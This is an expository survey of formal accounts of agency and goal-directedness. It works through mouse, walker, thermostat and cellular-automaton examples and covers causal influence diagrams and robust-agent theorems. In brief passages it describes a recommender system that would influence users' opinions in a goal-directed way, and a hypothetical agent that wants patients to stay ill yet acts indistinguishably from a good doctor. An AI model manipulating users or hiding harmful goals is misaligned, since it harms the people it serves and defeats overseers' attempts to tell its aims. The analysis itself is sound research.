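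Their remedy is to leave the system's actions out of the target variables, but the modeller must also exclude anything that records those actions. For example, the square where the mouse ends up is not an action, but it shows which way the mouse went, so a utility function that rewards the left-hand square also gives the mouse a score of 0.69. Similarly, the lectern gets the maximum score if the modeller lists "move" among its possible acts and takes its location as the target, because MEG compares a goal only with a uniform guess. Dennett's criterion requires a comparison with the best alternative, which *Agents and Devices* comes closer to providing.

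In the balloon experiments, the trivial goal could not be selected because it was not on the list of candidates. In the walker example, it is on the list. With four kinds of weather and two acts, there are sixteen goals that each assign an act to every kind of weather. A second walker, for comparison, takes an umbrella in drizzle and sun but never in snow or a downpour.

| Probability of being an agent | Sensible walker | Second walker |
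|---|---|---|
| only goal permitted: be equipped for the weather | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| all sixteen goals permitted, equally weighted | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With all sixteen goals, the method can no longer distinguish the two walkers. It still favours "agent" for both, but only because the agent family assumes a single error rate for all kinds of weather, an assumption unrelated to whether a walker has a purpose.

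Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that includes every computable device and every computable goal, giving less weight to those with longer descriptions. Any agent can be rewritten as a device by combining its goal with a general planner, which adds a fixed number of bits to the description. The evidence can therefore favour the agent family over the device family by at most a fixed factor, however long the observation lasts. Since goals may reward actions, the trivial goal of acting exactly as the device does sets a similar limit in the other direction, unless the device acts randomly. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simple explanations relied on the same kind of fixed increase in description length.

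One possible solution is to penalise descriptions that take a long time to compute. But Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, because the penalty would count the computation devices use for planning but not the computation agents use for it. They suggest counting the length of a goal twice to compensate. This correction may be sensible, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large it should be.

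### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Much of their argument uses variations on the mouse example.

Rajcic and Søgaard consider a variation with no cheese, in which wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. They conclude that the definition counts every system as directed towards whatever it cannot affect. In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Neither case is a strong objection to MEG. When nothing the mouse does can change its expected utility, the family of policies for that utility contains only the uniform one, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the score is 0 when there is no cheese, but object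 that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is the right result if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness. A caged mouse may badly want the cheese outside, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

A system may also pursue a goal that it lacks the ability to reach. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests an agent's capabilities,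 then changes its grid without changing the task's difficulty. It also examines the agent's internal representations.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's next case, two mice choose at the same moment while each observes the other's choice. A causal model of this contains a loop, so the usual calculations don't work, and methods from game theory quickly require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows. A defender can remove the loop by dividing time into steps, so that each mouse sees only the other's previous move, and then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment, as Ben was part of Ann's. The resulting score is valid only while the second mouse keeps to the same policy, which is a serious limitation if it is adapting to the first.

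Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goals are no easier to identify by looking inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. It did no better than chance. They infer that systems do not encode goals directly, because many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence, because sorting points into two groups is hardly the pursuit of a goal. Networks with different weights can also compute the same function, so a method based on their activity might succeed where one based on raw weights fails.

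Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that anyone who justifies attributions by their usefulness, as Dennett does, must give up objective measurement. Dennett's answer to the Martians applies here too. Once a modeller has fixed the possible acts, the target variables, the environment and the model of error, anyone who does the calculation for the 80 per cent mouse will get 0.19. Observers can still disagree about those choices, and the score doesn't show which are right. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as useful heuristics, provided that users state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a result that depends on such choices should be called objective.

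Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, an end to its hunger, or anything yellow. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the grid, the goals "get cheese" and "get something yellow" have the same score for every policy, so watching the mouse for longer will not distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the circumstances in which someone takes it. To find out which goal the mouse has, an experimenter would have to put down white cheese and a yellow sponge and see which one it approaches.

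## Testing how an agent responds to a changed world

We can change the world, for example by putting down white cheese and a yellow sponge, and see how the mouse responds. Some researchers have based a definition of agency on this kind of experiment, and others have used it to prove what capable agents must know. Both groups use causal models, which describe what usually happens and what would happen if someone interfered with the world.

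### Causal models and influence diagrams

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ).

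The network is causal if its arrows run from causes to effects, so that it also gives correct probabilities after an intervention. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which replaces that variable's table and leaves the other tables unchanged.

Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of mornings, and the street is wet on 90 per cent of rainy mornings and 10 per cent of dry ones. If the walker sees a wet street, her probability of rain rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93. If she wets the street herself with a hose, it stays at 0.6. As *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) explains, an intervention affects only what lies downstream of it, while an observation can also be evidence about causes. A network with the arrow reversed, from wet street to rain, would fit records of the two equally well, but it would predict that using the hose raises the probability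 of rain to 0.93.

A causal influence diagram adds decisions and utilities to such a network. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) combines Ronald Howard and James Matheson's influence diagrams with Judea Pearl's causal reading of the arrows. In the diagram for the umbrella problem, arrows run from the rain and the umbrella decision to the utility. An arrow from the sky to the decision shows that the walker sees the sky before she chooses. The diagram doesn't include a probability table for the decision, because the agent's policy supplies it.

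### Agents as systems that would adapt

Modellers usually stipulate which variables are decisions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose finding out by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Such a rock can be wrongly classed as an agent by measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour, because these measures are based only on what the rock actually does.

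The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The diagram has three variables in a chain: the mouse's choice D, its position X and its utility U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not.

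Kenton and colleagues then give each variable a partner, called a mechanism variable, which determines how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. An experimenter can change the first two and watch the third:

| Change | Chance of cheese if it steps left | Chance of cheese if it steps right | Best choice |
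|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.7 | right |
| cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | left |
| ice reverses 75 per cent of steps | 0.7 | 0.3 | left |
| both changes | 0.3 | 0.7 | right |

The mouse has to be able to learn about the change. One can put it in the altered grid repeatedly until its behaviour settles, and then record its policy. If the policy follows the last column, arrows run from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D.

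These arrows show that the mouse responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. The full procedure separates the two:

1. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed and change the first. If the second changes, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V. Stop W from affecting anything downstream and check that V's mechanism still responds to W's. Then restore W's effects, stop V from affecting anything downstream, and check that the response disappears. An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal.
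3. If the arrow is terminal, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The arrow from the ice fails the first check, because the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice if it gets the cheese half the time wherever it ends up. The arrow from the cheese passes both checks. It passes the first because U has no downstream effects to cut off. It passes the second because the mouse stops adjusting its policy to the location of the cheese when the experimenter makes it end up on the right whichever way it steps. So D is a decision, U is a utility, and X is neither.

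Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. For example, agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, since a mouse that changed its mind for no reason would produce false arrows. Another assumption is that no two agents share a utility. If a person and a robot work towards the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would also treat Ann and Ben, who win only if their choices match, as one agent.

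The procedure can correct a diagram that looks harmless. An earlier proposal for content recommendation would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, to remove the system's incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model is built from records of past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content will change the model, and so the system's policy. The system would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The mechanism variables show this connection, which is missing from the original diagram.

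### The rewired thermostat

A thermostat normally turns on a heater when the room gets cold. As Levine describes, if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead, it turns on the air conditioner when the room gets cold and makes the room even colder. The thermostat does not change its policy when its actions have a different effect, so it is not an agent under the definition.

A thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that it would control an air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy is frozen and would not adapt to a changed world, but training in that world would have produced a different policy.

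The result of the test therefore depends on whether the experimenter makes the change before or after the design stage. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But it also means two people can test the same device, reach opposite answers and both be right about what they tested.

The choice of variables also matters. In another of their examples, a blueprint determines how someone builds a thermometer, which determines whether its readings are correct. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint counts as a decision and correctness as a utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out correctness makes it the utility. Abel and colleagues use this dependence to support their claim that agency depends on a frame. But once the variables and the stage of intervention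 are fixed, the experiment has a definite result, and the rock fails whatever goal we assign it.

### What a robust agent must know

A frozen policy can still respond to a change if it takes a description of the change as an input. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what such a system must know to respond well. They consider local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as a constant or, for a yes-or-no variable, the opposite value. These interventions make sense whichever way the causal arrows run. In a mixture of interventions, each happens with a stated probability.

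The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. This covers the walker, who cannot change the weather, but not the mouse, whose choice changes its position.
- No single decision is best in every possible state of the environment.
- The observer knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent knows which intervention is in force.
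- The agent performs well under every mixture of local interventions, including ones that hide some of its observations.

**Theorem.** For almost all causal influence diagrams that satisfy the first two assumptions, the agent's optimal policies under all these interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility.

"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of utility but never its average. Such a variable doesn't affect which decision is best, so it can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

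### The switching argument

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Levine explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Treatment A cures 90 per cent of patients who have a hidden factor and 10 per cent of those who lack it, while treatment B cures half of all patients. Whether each treatment would cure a particular patient is a fact about that patient and does not depend on the agent's choice. A cure has utility 1 and any other outcome has utility 0.

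The experimenter now gives patients the factor with probability α and tells the agent so. The expected utilities are

EU(A) = 0.9α + 0.1(1 − α) and EU(B) = 0.5.

They are equal when α is 0.5, so an optimal agent chooses B below that point and A above it.

An observer can run the calculation backwards. Suppose she knows every number except A's cure rate in patients with the factor, which she calls x. If the agent switches at α\*, then

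x = (0.5 − 0.1(1 − α\*)) / α\*.

If the agent switches to A at 0.5, then x = 0.9. If it switches at 0.8, then x = 0.6, so it is acting as if A cured only 60 per cent of these patients. If A actually cures 90 per cent of them, the agent that switches at 0.8 chooses the worse treatment between 0.5 and 0.8. Just below 0.8, it still chooses B, which cures 50 per cent of patients, when A would cure about 74 per cent.

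Each switch point gives one equation, which can be solved for only one unknown. If the observer knew neither of A's cure rates, a switch at 0.5 would fit 0.8 and 0.2 as well as 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and Everitt solve this problem by mixing the intervention they want to learn about with one whose result they already know. In the treatment example, the first intervention could give every patient the factor and make B useless, so that A cures with probability x and B never does. The second could make B work for every patient and A for none. If the first happens with probability q, then A is worth qx and B is worth 1 − q. The agent switches where these are equal, so x = (1 − q) / q. A switch at about 0.526 gives x = 0.9. To calculate this, the observer needs to know only the utility function and the switch point.

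Doing the same with patients who lack the factor gives a switch at about 0.909 and a cure rate of 0.1. Since the two rates differ, the factor must affect whether A works. The observer can then learn how common the factor is, without measuring it in anyone, by leaving it alone and measuring A's success rate across all patients. If that rate is 0.34, 30 per cent of patients have the factor, because 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. In general, the method starts with the variables closest to the utility and works backwards through their causes.

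### Agents that make mistakes

Regret is the amount by which a policy's expected utility falls short of the best possible. A second theorem shows that an observer can recover an approximate causal model if the agent's regret is never more than δ, and that the model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the first version of the treatment example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.04 might switch anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, so the observer's estimate of x could be anywhere from about 0.83 to 0.99. She may also miss weak causal links, but the method never adds false ones.

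Richens and Everitt tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a choice between two decisions and two hidden yes-or-no variables, and the algorithm had to work out which variable caused the other. When the regret limit was 30 per cent of the original difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the algorithm was right in about 90 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The agents were simulations that calculated the best decision from the true environment and sometimes replaced it with a worse one. The results therefore show that the extraction method tolerates mistakes by the agent, but they are not evidence about what trained systems learn.

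Conversely, anyone who has a causal model of all the relevant variables can work out the best policy under any of these interventions, for any utility function that depends on those variables. An approximate model gives policies with small regret. What an agent learns in pursuing one goal is therefore enough to pursue others in the same environment.

The two directions together limit what training can achieve. Suppose a program learns to predict a disease from a symptom and has unlimited records of both. As with the rain and the street, the records may not show which causes which. If so, no training method that relies on them alone can guarantee good predictions after every intervention, because an observer could use those predictions to work out the direction of causation.

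Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. Their version avoids the problem of trivial models. A doorstop regulates a door with a single internal state, but nobody could learn the causes of the door's movements by telling the doorstop about interventions. However, the result assumes that an agent does well after an arbitrary change to any part of its environment, and few real agents would. Richens and Everitt expect, but do not prove, that agents which cope with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, and that the theorem extends to decisions that affect the environment.

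### Goals that take many steps

Levine also reports a companion theorem from 2025, by Richens, Everitt and David Abel, about agents that pursue goals with several steps. If an agent can handle a large enough family of these goals, an algorithm can extract the environment's transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action) from the agent's policy. For goals that chain together n sub-goals, the error in each probability is at most proportional to 1/√n, even for agents that usually fail at these goals.

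The icy grid illustrates why longer goals reveal more. Suppose the mouse slips 25 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to find out that rate. She gives the mouse a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a left-hand lever and then slip at most k times in 100 steps, or press a right-hand lever and then slip more than k times. As the observer raises k, a mouse that knows the ice well switches to the left-hand lever when k reaches 25, so she can infer the slip rate from the value of k at which it switches.

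A less reliable mouse might sometimes choose the worse lever, but only if that lever offers at least half the better one's chance of success. It switches somewhere between 23 and 27, so the observer's error is at most about 0.02. Near the ends of this range, the mouse may fail more often than it succeeds. If the goal has 10,000 steps instead of 100, the error falls tenfold, to about 0.002, as the 1/√n bound would suggest.

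Single-step goals do not require a world-model of this kind. If the mouse only has to reach the right-hand square on its next move, it should step right whenever its chance of slipping is below 50 per cent. Its policy is the same whether that chance is 1 per cent or 49 per cent. An agent can therefore achieve such goals perfectly by knowing only the best action for each one, so an observer cannot recover the probabilities from its policy.

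### What the policy does not reveal

Richens and Everitt say that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model. Their precise claim is that the agent's policy is informationally equivalent to such a model, so anyone with the whole policy could work out the model. Levine points out that this leaves open how, or whether, the model is represented inside the agent. A table listing the best treatment for every mixture of interventions would satisfy the theorem, even though it contained no cure rates. Such a table would be enormous for an environment with many variables, which is a reason to expect real agents to store something more compact, but the form it would take does not follow from the theorem.

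Testing whether a system uses an internal representation of the world requires looking inside it, because its policy alone cannot provide direct evidence. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity and altered it. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training, which is direct evidence that the model used the representation.

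The theorems also require the observer to know the agent's utility function, or to have set its goal herself, so that she can interpret each switch. If she knows neither the goal nor the world-model, she cannot separate the two, even with interventions. Suppose that an agent, like the perverse walker, wants patients to stay ill and believes that each treatment works exactly when it really fails. If the experimenter says that A will work and B will not, this agent expects the opposite and prescribes A, hoping to do harm. It makes the same choice as a well-informed doctor under every intervention, so the observer cannot use switch points to tell them apart. She can rule out the harmful agent only by assuming that the agent wants cures or that it believes what it is told.

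## Finding an agent in a physical world

In the diagram, the mouse on the icy floor can step left or right. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the exact state of the mouse and its surroundings fixes which way it will step. Shah points to this problem in remarking that one cannot apply a Cartesian frame directly to such laws. If the model of the walker includes the exact state of her brain, her matrix shrinks to a single row and she controls nothing, like the powerless bystander. A physical account of agency therefore has to explain where the other rows come from. It also has to locate the agent, because a list of particles and their positions doesn't show which ones belong to the walker.

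### Options as what a description leaves out

Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, argues that an agent's other options come from an incomplete description. Treating something as an agent means disregarding some of the physical links that lead to its behaviour. For example, a gas heats up when it is compressed, whether by a person pushing a piston or by a wind driving air down a mountainside. Someone studying the gas can treat either the person or the wind as an agent, because they are not studying what made the person push or the wind blow.

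Rovelli distinguishes several kinds of agent by what the observer ignores. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an external agent if we aren't interested in why it came. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, whose workings we could reconstruct. A person deciding whether to open the door is an independent agent, whose workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

Rovelli uses the difference between macroscopic and microscopic descriptions to describe a choice by an independent agent. A macroscopic description of the walker's morning covers her movements and the weather but not the molecules in her brain. Many microscopic states fit the same macroscopic history up to eight o'clock. Each follows deterministic laws, but some lead to her taking the umbrella and others to her leaving it. Her options are the macroscopic futures consistent with her macroscopic past.

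This makes options compatible with determinism, but it also means that an agent has options only when its choice is unpredictable. Suppose the walker's habits and the forecast are enough to predict that she will take her umbrella. Only one macroscopic future is then open, yet leaving the umbrella is still a row in her frame. Rovelli accepts that a chess computer's rules can determine its move, and he classes the computer as an internal agent. But to find that move, the program may have to compare it with moves it will not make. A frame for the program needs those moves as rows, but they are not among the open macroscopic futures.

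Rovelli also explains why choices affect the future and not the past. The microscopic laws work equally well in both directions of time. When two balls collide, we can hold a ball's earlier velocity fixed and say the collision changed the later one, or hold the later velocity fixed and say the collision changed the earlier one. The direction has to come from the growth of entropy. In his model, a hot body occasionally touches a cooler one that consists of N parts. Each contact usually passes heat to one part, which then stays warmer than the others for a while. This selects one of N alternatives, which generates log₂ N bits of information.

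Rovelli requires the entropy produced to exceed this information, arguing that information must come from somewhere. With bodies at 400 and 300 kelvin, a choice between two alternatives takes at least about 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat, far less than the energy needed to lift an umbrella, and with no temperature difference there is no choice. This gives time a physical direction, which Garrabrant's partitions could not do.

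The hot body has no beliefs or goals, and it "chooses" only as a die does. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that Rovelli's account is too weak because it makes every interacting system an agent. This is true of external agents, and the hot body suggests that the standard for independent agents is not much higher. Barzegar and colleagues propose that an agent must also model its environment, by organising the data it receives and using the result in later interactions. Their own standard is undemanding too, since they say that a system of four electrons can have the structure needed for modelling and add in a footnote that even a single electron could in principle qualify.

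### Starting from what an agent can change

Chiribella (2018), in *Agents, subsystems, and the conservation of information*, starts from a physical system with a set of states and a set of transformations it can undergo. An agent is any subset of those transformations, interpreted as the ones the agent can carry out. From this subset, Chiribella derives the agent's subsystem, the part of the system that the agent alone can affect.

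For example, a system of two lamps, each on or off, has four states. We allow every function from the set of states to itself as a transformation. Ann can leave the first lamp alone, flip it, turn it on or turn it off.

1. Find every transformation that gives the same result whether it comes before or after any of Ann's. Chiribella assigns these to an imaginary opponent, the maximal adversary. Here they are exactly the four things one can do to the second lamp.
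2. Treat two states as the same if the adversary can turn one into the other or turn both into the same third state, and extend this along chains of states. The adversary can turn the second lamp off, so the state of that lamp no longer matters.
3. Two groups of states remain, one with the first lamp on and one with it off. These are the states of Ann's subsystem, which is therefore the first lamp.

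In quantum mechanics, the same procedure recovers the standard description of one part of a two-part system.

Now suppose that Ann can only leave the first lamp alone or flip it. Two flips have the same result in either order, so the adversary can flip the lamp too. Sixteen transformations now commute with Ann's, and together they connect all four states, so her subsystem has only one state. She can change the lamp, but no part of the system is hers alone. In one of Chiribella's quantum examples, the agent and the maximal adversary have exactly the same operations.

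Chiribella points out that this definition captures only one aspect of agency and leaves out gathering information and making decisions. It also does not explain choice under determinism. If the only transformations in a closed universe are letting the laws run for one step, two steps and so on, they all commute, so the adversary can do whatever the agent can. Each state then belongs to the same group as the states it develops into, and nothing the agent does changes the state of its subsystem. The agent can change that state only if the list includes transformations that the laws would not bring about by themselves.

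Chiribella therefore takes choice as basic, as Garrabrant does, whereas Rovelli tries to explain it. Chiribella derives the boundary of the agent's subsystem, but only after someone supplies the list of actions. In a Cartesian frame, the modeller has to supply the environment's states as well as the actions.

### Scoring goals against a pattern of cells

Other researchers start from a physical description of a world and try to work out which goals its parts have. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) aims to define preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, for a world whose description doesn't list the agents.

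His world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that each have one of finitely many values, with a rule that gives the next state of all the cells from the present one. A structure is a pattern of values on some finite set of cells at a particular time step. A utility function u assigns a number to each complete history of the world. Bayes's rule gives the probability that u is the structure's goal:

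P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure).

Oesterheld grants that a structure's "true intentions" do not really exist in a purely physical world. He therefore reads the utility function u as the goal of an imaginary entity that chose the structure. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen it. He suggests a prior P(u) that gives more weight to utility functions with shorter descriptions in some programming language.

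Suppose a structure has three cells, each on or off, so eight patterns are possible. Two patterns, including the actual one, keep a nearby light on. Disorder increases equally under all eight. If several patterns serve its goal equally well, the imaginary chooser picks among them at random. Each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves that goal's prior probability. The table compares three candidate goals in two programming languages.

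| Goal | Chance of choosing this pattern | Bits in language 1 | Probability | Bits in language 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| increase disorder | 1/8 | 4 | 0.29 | 4 | 0.57 |
| keep the light on | 1/2 | 5 | 0.57 | 8 | 0.14 |
| have exactly this pattern | 1 | 8 | 0.14 | 8 | 0.29 |

In the first language, the light is the most probable goal. Disorder has a simpler description, but its increase is weak evidence that it is the goal, because any pattern would have increased it. Oesterheld makes the same point about entropy, which rises with or without the structure. The third goal fits perfectly, but naming one of eight patterns takes three bits. This lowers the goal's prior by a factor of eight, which cancels the factor of eight it gains by singling out one pattern. The method therefore gives some protection against goals that merely restate what the structure is.

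The second language has no short expression for the light, so disorder becomes the most probable goal even though the physical facts are the same. Description lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, so a large enough structure could provide enough evidence to outweigh the difference. But the structure is the only evidence, and a small one may not provide enough.

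The likelihood P(structure | u) also depends on a theory of rational choice. Taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem is good evidence that a structure wants money if rational agents follow evidential decision theory, but not if they follow causal decision theory. Oesterheld says that specifying the likelihood seems to require settling which theory is correct.

The method gives a probability distribution over goals for every structure, so it neither needs nor finds a boundary around the agent. A patch of ten cells contains 1,023 non-empty sets of cells, and each counts as a structure. Oesterheld hopes the method will give meaningless structures high probabilities only for utility functions that assign the same value to all histories, which would not affect any decision. He acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might still dominate the total. This is hard to check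 because the full calculation is incomputable.

### Programs that the universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) identifies an agent with a program and locates it wherever the universe runs that program. The approach was developed in response to a problem with AIXI. The laws of physics do not single out an observer, so AIXI would need "bridge rules" to connect the physical world with its camera and motors. It would also give too much weight to events that are simple from its viewpoint. For example, it might seriously consider that physics will change when all its camera's pixels turn black, even though covering a camera is no reason to doubt physics.

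Their method takes as input a hypothesis about both the physical state of the universe and the output of every program in some set. An operation, the bridge transform, then determines which facts about programs the physical state reveals. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for an unlit one, so the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.3. If the output made no difference to the lamp, this upper limit would be 1. The transform never establishes that a program is not running, since the program might affect physical details that the hypothesis leaves out.

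Asking what would follow from a different output makes sense only if the hypothesis does not fix the output. Kosoy reports that with ordinary probabilities, the transform implies that almost every program is always running. Infra-Bayesian beliefs are therefore sets of distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the members, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set.

To measure how well a program pursues a goal, Kosoy and Appel compare it with random policies:

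g = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G\*)], where π is drawn at random from ξ.

G\* is the program's actual policy, L is the expected loss under the goal, and ξ is a probability distribution over policies. Suppose the walker's goal is to be suitably equipped, and she follows the best of her four policies, which is to take her umbrella only when the sky is dark. If ξ gives each policy equal probability, a random policy does as well with probability 1/4, so g is 2 bits.

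This measure takes the goal as given. Kosoy later proposed using it in reverse, to infer the goal. The probability of a utility function U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[π does at least as well as G\* according to U],

where K(U) is the length of the shortest description of U. A goal is therefore probable if it is simple and few random policies would serve it as well as the program does. The formula resembles Oesterheld's, with random policies in place of random structures.

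The result depends heavily on ξ. Suppose a program takes 1,000 bits to describe and its policy consists of 10,000 yes-or-no choices. If ξ gives every policy equal probability, a random policy matches the program exactly with probability 2^(−10,000). The trivial goal of acting exactly as this program does then scores 10,000 bits minus about 1,000 for its description, or about 9,000. A more ordinary goal that leaves 2,000 of the choices open scores only 8,000 bits, even before we subtract its description length, so the trivial goal scores higher. Kosoy and Appel suggest that ξ should give simple policies higher probability. A random policy then matches the program with probability about 2^(−1,000), and the trivial goal's score falls to about zero. But what counts as simple again depends on the programming language.

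The modeller also has to supply a prior over hypotheses and a format for the programs' inputs and outputs. One program might map what the walker sees to what she decides, and a larger one might also compute how her umbrella moves. If the universe runs both, the modeller still has to decide which one is the agent, and so where the agent's boundary lies.

The theory also restricts which goals an agent can have. Since further programs might always be running unnoticed, Kosoy and Appel require that an agent's loss never increases when the universe runs more of them. For example, a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, might have two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. It must rank having neither as the worst outcome and having both as the best. Death is therefore the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of it can never make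 things worse. People seem able to prefer non-existence to great suffering, so the theory would misdescribe them. Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, including that people are not perfect physicalists. Kosoy still considers this the strongest objection to the theory.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that choices of this kind are unavoidable. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions, and claim that each requires a commitment from the observer:

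- **Boundary:** the agent is distinct from its surroundings. The observer chooses where to draw the line.
- **Source of action:** the agent produces its own actions, as a bird does when it flaps its wings, unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The observer chooses the causal variables, which Kenton and colleagues agree can change the verdict.
- **Goal:** the agent's behaviour serves some goal. The observer needs a principle for excluding empty goals, such as a rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
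- **Adaptation:** the agent adjusts what it does to its inputs. The observer chooses which changes in behaviour count.

These commitments make up a reference frame. Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is also relative to a frame.

We can test the claim about adaptation on three systems: a rock, a walker who takes her umbrella whenever it rained the day before, and a walker who starts with the same rule but switches to following the forecast if the rule fails too often.

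| Possible meaning of "adaptive" | Rock | Walker with a fixed rule | Walker who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| its output depends on the latest input | no | yes | yes |
| its response to the same input changes with experience | no | no | yes |
| the function from its whole history to its output changes | no | no | no |

The last row has only one answer because a learner's entire way of learning can count as one fixed function. Abel and colleagues are therefore right that "is it adaptive?" has no answer until someone defines "adaptive". But once we choose a row, its answers are settled, and no row counts the rock as adaptive but not the learner. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which does not follow from the need to choose one.

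The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a train's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the ground or to another train. The difference causes no difficulty because exact rules convert one measurement into the other, and some quantities are the same in every frame. The theory of Cartesian frames partly does the same for options, since biextensionally equivalent frames agree on what the agent can ensure, control and observe. There are no comparable rules yet for relating frames that disagree about goals or adaptation.

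A natural reply is that some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between them, but mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible criterion. If someone draws the agent's boundary around the left half of the walker's body, they need to track a constant stream of signals from the right half to predict what the left half will do. The sky and the forecast may be enough to predict her behavior if the boundary is around her whole body. Observers with very different interests can agree that the second boundary makes prediction easier.

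Rovelli's account suggests a second criterion, although he doesn't use it to rank frames. His macroscopic variables have partly closed dynamics, meaning that one can roughly predict them from each other alone. This is true of the positions of umbrellas and rain clouds over short periods, but not of the positions of a thousand molecules picked at random from both. Whether a set of variables has this property doesn't depend on which variables an observer chooses to use.

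A good frame should also keep working when circumstances change. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which could be described as its goal. If someone rewires the heating so that this setting produces 25 degrees, an observer who thinks the thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 will expect it to choose another setting, while one who thinks its output is stuck will correctly predict that the setting stays the same.

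These criteria can rule out many frames and still leave more than one. Barzegar and colleagues count both an ant and its anthill as agents, depending on the level of description. Both frames can be useful, since one may better predict where an ant goes and the other where the colony finds food. The choice of frame matters more for a single total, such as Oesterheld's sum of welfare over all structures. A sum that includes both the ants and the anthill may count the same interests twice, and accurate predictions at both levels do not show how much weight each should have.
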